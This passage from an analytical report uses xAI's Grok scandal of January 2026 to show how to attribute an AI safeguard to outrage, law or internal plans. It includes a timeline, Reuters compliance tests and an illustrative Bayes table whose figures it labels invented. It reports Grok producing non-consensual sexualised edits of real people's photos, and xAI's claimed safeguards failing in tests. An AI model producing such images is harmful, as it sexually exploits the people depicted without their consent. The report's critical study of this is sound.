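The survey did contain one possible comparison. About 29% of respondents worked for organisations that operated in Europe, where the GDPR clearly applied, while 60% worked for organisations active only in North America. Once the model included the other variables, developers' practices had no significant association with where their organisation operated. That could be because American firms adopted European standards without being obliged to, or because the law had little effect on anyone. Ayalon and colleagues cite another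 survey, of 362 software team members in 23 countries, which found that privacy practices depended mainly on an organisation's culture and less on the regulations where it was based.

Researchers designing a survey for attribution would question the same engineers before and after a law, including some at companies the law does not cover. They would ask which safeguards the engineers' products have and when each went live, and leave questions about the law until the end.

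## Several pressures at once: Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

At the start of January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok caused an international scandal by digitally undressing people in photographs. Users, journalists, politicians and regulators objected within days of one another, and xAI restricted the feature in stages over the same fortnight. Comparison groups are little help in separating the effects of these pressures, because one company faced them all almost at once. Researchers can instead examine which explanation fits each detail of the case.

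xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and at the time it owned the social media platform X. People could use Grok in three places. It had a public account on X, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask for a change, and the account would post the result for everyone to see. X also had a built-in chat feature, Grok in X. Finally, Grok had its own app and website, where images stayed private unless users shared them. The website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since August 2025.

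Around 29 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could edit images on the platform with Grok, and on 31 December he posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and her colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

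### The sequence

Most of the dates below come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, and from a statement by the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026).

| January 2026 | Outside pressure | Action by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation. | |
| 4 | | xAI strengthens its filters against sexualised images of children, by its own later account. |
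| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its first analysis. Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January. | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026. | X limits image requests to the public account to paying users (9 January in some sources). |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline expires. | X and xAI reply to Ofcom. |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does. | |
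| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation. | |
| 14 | California opens an investigation. | X announces wider restrictions. |
| 20 | | xAI's restrictions cover Grok's website too, by its own later account. |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation. | |

Some of these dates differ between sources. Conger and colleagues date the restriction to paying users to 8 January, while AI Forensics gives 9 January. Both dates would be consistent with X making the change on the evening of 8 January in California. X posted about the wider restrictions at 22:56 UTC on 14 January, according to the time encoded in the post's identifier. That was mid-afternoon in California and four minutes before midnight in Paris, and AI Forensics lists the post under 15 January.

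Time zones do not explain every difference in the reported dates. AI Forensics dates the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks to 12 January, but Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, places Indonesia's on Saturday the 10th and Malaysia's on Sunday the 11th.

The hour matters most for California, because its attorney general announced an investigation on the same day that X announced its restrictions. Muvija M and Tabahriti (2026), in *UK PM Starmer says X moves to comply with UK law*, report that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told parliament that day that he had heard that morning X was acting to comply. Noon in London is 4 a.m. in California, so X had almost certainly decided to act before the attorney general announced the investigation, although it could have expected one.

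### What changed on X

AI Forensics collected 20,000 images, unfiltered by subject, that Grok's public account posted between 25 December and 1 January. People wore minimal clothing in 53% of them. By 13–14 January, that share had fallen below 10%.

X announced the restriction about an hour before the end of that second period, so it was probably working before the announcement. On 6 January, users could still get results with requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini", according to Fortune (2026), so the main change on X happened between 6 and 14 January.

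AI Forensics counted the images Grok posted, not the requests it received, so the fall from 53% to under 10% does not measure refusals. The people making requests had also changed. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the limit to paying users and almost all of them afterwards. That limit could explain the whole fall only if verified users had made such images less than 10% of the time and everyone else more than 65%. A gap that wide is unlikely, so X had probably added a filter as well. Some users may also have lost interest or been put off by the outcry.

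Conger and colleagues give separate evidence of a filter. They found that after X's announcement, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The earlier limit to paying users stopped free users from making requests in public replies to the Grok account, but TechSpot reported that free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app.

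### What changed in the app and on the website

X's announcement of 14 January covered the public account and Grok in X, but not Grok's own app and website. An observer who treated "Grok" as one product would therefore have been wrong about whether the safeguard was deployed.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked it to put the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok complied 45 times out of 55 (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and 29 times out of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January, according to the full report in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. If the attempts were independent and nothing had changed, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not say whether they had altered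 anything between the two rounds.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which refused every time. So refusing such prompts was technically possible in January 2026, and xAI's main competitors were already doing it.

xAI's account of the same weeks is different. In March its lawyers wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" against images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least 20 January, including on Grok's website. They were answering Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against online sexual abuse and had taken the companies to court. But Reuters' second round took place a week after 20 January. On 9 March Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

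The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) found that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective. The judge noted that the companies claimed it was impossible to make child abuse images with Grok but also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They had rerun Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok in X refused them, which is poor evidence about the website. On 26 March the court barred xAI from producing non-consensual undressing images of people living in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million.

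By mid-January, X had a working restriction on Grok's public account, with some gaps. xAI may have introduced a restriction on the app and website around 20 January, but it let through most of what the reporters asked for.

### Four tests for a single case

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of a single case against the distinct evidence each predicts. Researchers commonly distinguish four tests, based on whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to support it. The table applies these tests to the claim that the hypothetical newspaper story about a chatbot that wrote threatening letters caused the company's filter.

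| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation becomes slightly more likely. | It becomes slightly less likely. | The company's managers read that newspaper. |
| Hoop | The explanation survives. | It is ruled out. | The story appeared before the managers decided to add the filter. |
| Smoking gun | The explanation gains strong support. | It becomes slightly less likely. | A manager's email orders the filter "because of today's story". |
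| Doubly decisive | The explanation gains strong support and its rivals are ruled out. | It is ruled out. | Complete records show that the story, and nothing else, prompted the filter. |

A smoking gun supports one explanation without excluding others, according to a 2014 article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*. Only doubly decisive evidence supports one and rules out the rest, and BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have any. A test is only as strong as the facts behind it, so a hoop test based on a doubtful date is no stronger than a straw-in-the-wind test.

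Rival explanations can also be true together. Collier (2011) treated them as mutually exclusive in a widely used guide to process tracing, but a 2019 addendum to the guide describes several other ways they can be related. In Grok's case, public outrage helped to create the legal threat. Images of undressed women had circulated on X for weeks, and a picture of the Princess of Wales in a bikini seems to have finally prompted Ofcom to act, according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

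### Was a fix already under way?

If xAI was already working on the restrictions before the outcry, there should be traces of that work from that time, but none are public. The explanation would fail a hoop test if outsiders could see xAI's plans. They can't, so the lack of a public record counts only slightly against it.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Musk promoted the editing feature with a bikini picture two weeks before X banned such edits, which would be odd if X had already planned the ban. On 6 January X's head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the platform's history. He did not mention the images, but the company had little commercial reason to turn the feature off that week.

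In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) adds that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small is less likely to have had a filter project well advanced, though it could still have been planning one. The speed of the change is not evidence of an advanced project, because a company can tighten an existing filter in days.

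The filters against sexualised images of children are the most likely exception. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) notes that xAI's own policy already prohibited sexualising children. xAI says it strengthened the filters on 4 January, before Ofcom first contacted it, and it might well have fixed a failure to enforce its own rule without a regulator's involvement. But the French government had called the content "clearly illegal" on 2 January, and the 4 January date comes from xAI's lawyers.

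### Outrage or legal threat?

Public outrage and the legal threat both came before the main restrictions, so both explanations pass the obvious hoop test. Telling them apart depends on the form X's restrictions took.

Either regulatory pressure or public outrage could explain why X limited the feature to paying users. The limit came within about a day of the Commission's order and Ofcom's deadline, but it was an odd way to satisfy a regulator, because paying for an unlawful image doesn't make it lawful. Downing Street complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The limit reduced the number of images people saw, which would help calm the outrage. It also made users easier to identify, which would help X blame them, as Musk had done on 3 January when he said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

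X announced two rules on 14 January. One stopped the public account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and it applied to all users in every country. For the other, X said it would block the public account and Grok in X from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places "where it's illegal".

The second rule is nearly conclusive evidence that the law caused its form. Outrage is not confined to countries with a suitable statute, so a company responding to outrage alone would have had little reason to limit the rule to those countries. Other evidence also points to the law. Two days earlier, Ofcom had pointed out that platforms could protect people in the UK without changing what users elsewhere see. A new British offence of creating sexual deepfakes was due to come into force that week. On the day of the announcement,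 Musk wrote that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. TechSpot reports that the block applied in the UK and that X gave legal compliance as the reason.

However, this evidence concerns only the rule that X announced, and there seems to be no published test comparing the same requests from countries inside and outside the block. It also does not show that the law made X act in the first place, because a company responding to outrage might have chosen the same boundary to concede as little as possible.

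The worldwide ban on editing is harder to attribute to any one country's law. Ofcom had said that British law did not require restrictions abroad. Outrage and commercial pressure explain a worldwide rule more easily. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and X could have lost users in many countries if the companies had agreed.

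But a legal threat could also have produced a worldwide rule. Authorities in France, Britain, India, Malaysia and other countries were looking into the images, and a single rule may have been easier to apply than a separate one for each country. The public account's posts were also visible across borders, so an image requested in a country that allowed it could be seen in one that did not. The worldwide ban is therefore only weak evidence that outrage led to the restrictions.

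X also restricted its own platform before xAI restricted the app and website. Legal pressure and scandal could each explain this order, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Regulators had more power over X. Ofcom said that gaps in the UK's Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone service, and AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's app and website. Scandal would also put pressure on X first, because that was where the public could see the images.

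### Putting numbers on the evidence

An analyst can make this reasoning explicit with Bayes' rule. The analyst gives each explanation a starting probability, estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true, multiplies the starting probability by those likelihoods, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. **Every starting probability and likelihood below is invented.** The example also assumes that only one of the three explanations was the main reason for the restrictions on X, and that each explanation's two likelihoods can be multiplied together.

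| | Public outrage | Legal threat | Fix already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of a block only "where it's illegal" | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Probability after that evidence | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Chance of a worldwide ban on editing | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Probability after both | 23% | 69% | 8% |

For the block "where it's illegal", multiplying each explanation's prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for outrage, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the legal threat and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for a fix already under way. These add up to 0.30, so the probability of the legal threat is 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%. The worldwide ban then moves some of that probability back to outrage.

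The result seems to favor the legal threat fairly clearly, but it depends on guesses that reasonable people could make differently. Someone who thinks X wanted to concede as little as possible might put the chance of the block at 30% instead of 10% if outrage was the cause. Someone who thinks a company under legal threat would restrict only the countries that demanded it might put the chance of the worldwide ban at 10% instead of 30% if the legal threat was the cause.

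| Change to the invented figures | Public outrage | Legal threat | Fix already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 69% | 8% |
| Outrage makes the block 30% likely | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| A legal threat makes the worldwide ban 10% likely | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Both changes | 69% | 23% | 8% |

Either change produces a tie, and making both reverses the answer. The public evidence is therefore too weak to rank outrage and the legal threat as causes of the restrictions as a whole. The explanation that a fix was already under way stays below 15% in every row, but it started with half the probability of the others.

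A dated engineering plan could change these probabilities much more. A mid-December plan that scheduled the editing ban would raise the probability that the fix was already under way from 8% to 81%, if such a plan was 50 times as likely to turn up in that case as otherwise. If such a plan exists, it may be among the records that the Commission ordered X to keep.

### Ofcom's account in October

In an update on 14 October 2026, Ofcom credited its own work with several changes. A regulator has an interest in making such claims, but these are specific enough to assess separately.

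During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. It says X made a series of changes "in response to our concerns", so that the age checks now apply consistently to content labelled as pornography. X already had age checks, so Ofcom is claiming credit only for extending them. The claim is plausible because the change addresses a specific fault Ofcom says it found. Outsiders would still need X's records to learn whether its engineers had already noticed the problem.

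Ofcom also reports new limits on the standalone Grok service, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). People with UK internet addresses can no longer use its image tools to view, make or share pornography, and its companion chatbots no longer hold sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Like OpenAI's age checks in Italy, these limits apply in only one country, so British pressure very probably caused them, even though Ofcom's legal power over the standalone service is incomplete.

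The evidence is weaker for Ofcom's claim that in January, "following engagement with Ofcom", the company stopped people from using the standalone service to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom had asked xAI for urgent clarification by 12 January. But the company told the Dutch court that this restriction was worldwide, so its scope does not suggest that British pressure in particular caused it. Several other governments were also pressing xAI in the same week. Reuters' late January results suggest that the restriction often failed.

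Ofcom had not decided by October whether X broke the law. It said it would issue a provisional view if it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had, but it does not appear to have issued one by early December. The Commission's investigation was also still open when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. Either decision could reveal more about what X knew and when, but a finding that X broke the law would not by itself explain why X changed Grok.

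### Existence, date, form and reach

xAI probably restricted the undressing of adults because of outside pressure. It was promoting the feature when the scandal began, and it had not followed competitors that refused such requests. The effects of public outrage and the legal threat cannot be separated, partly because one contributed to the other and partly because either might have been enough. The Dutch judge wrote that the companies took measures after a public outcry, but she was deciding whether the measures worked and did not need to determine which pressure produced them. The case for outside pressure is weaker for the children's filters, since xAI's own policy already required them.

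Pressure almost certainly determined the date as well, but the timing can't be attributed to any single event. The limit to paying users came before the Asian blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation, so neither can have caused it unless X anticipated them. Ofcom opened that investigation on 12 January, at most two days before the main restriction was working. Ofcom's first contact, on 5 January, left more time for X to respond, but so did the French investigation and the press coverage.

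X very probably limited one block to places "where it's illegal" because of the law, though it is unclear whether it was reacting to Ofcom, the new British offence or laws elsewhere. The worldwide editing ban and the restriction to paying users took forms that fit several explanations.

The scope of the restrictions has more than one cause. X began with its own platform, where the images were most visible and regulators had the most power. The limits on pornography in the standalone service apply only in the UK, and there is a good case for attributing them to Ofcom. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, which gives the company a new reason to keep its restrictions in Europe. A researcher who started testing Grok that week could easily mistake the ban for the cause of a safeguard that X had announced almost eleven months earlier.
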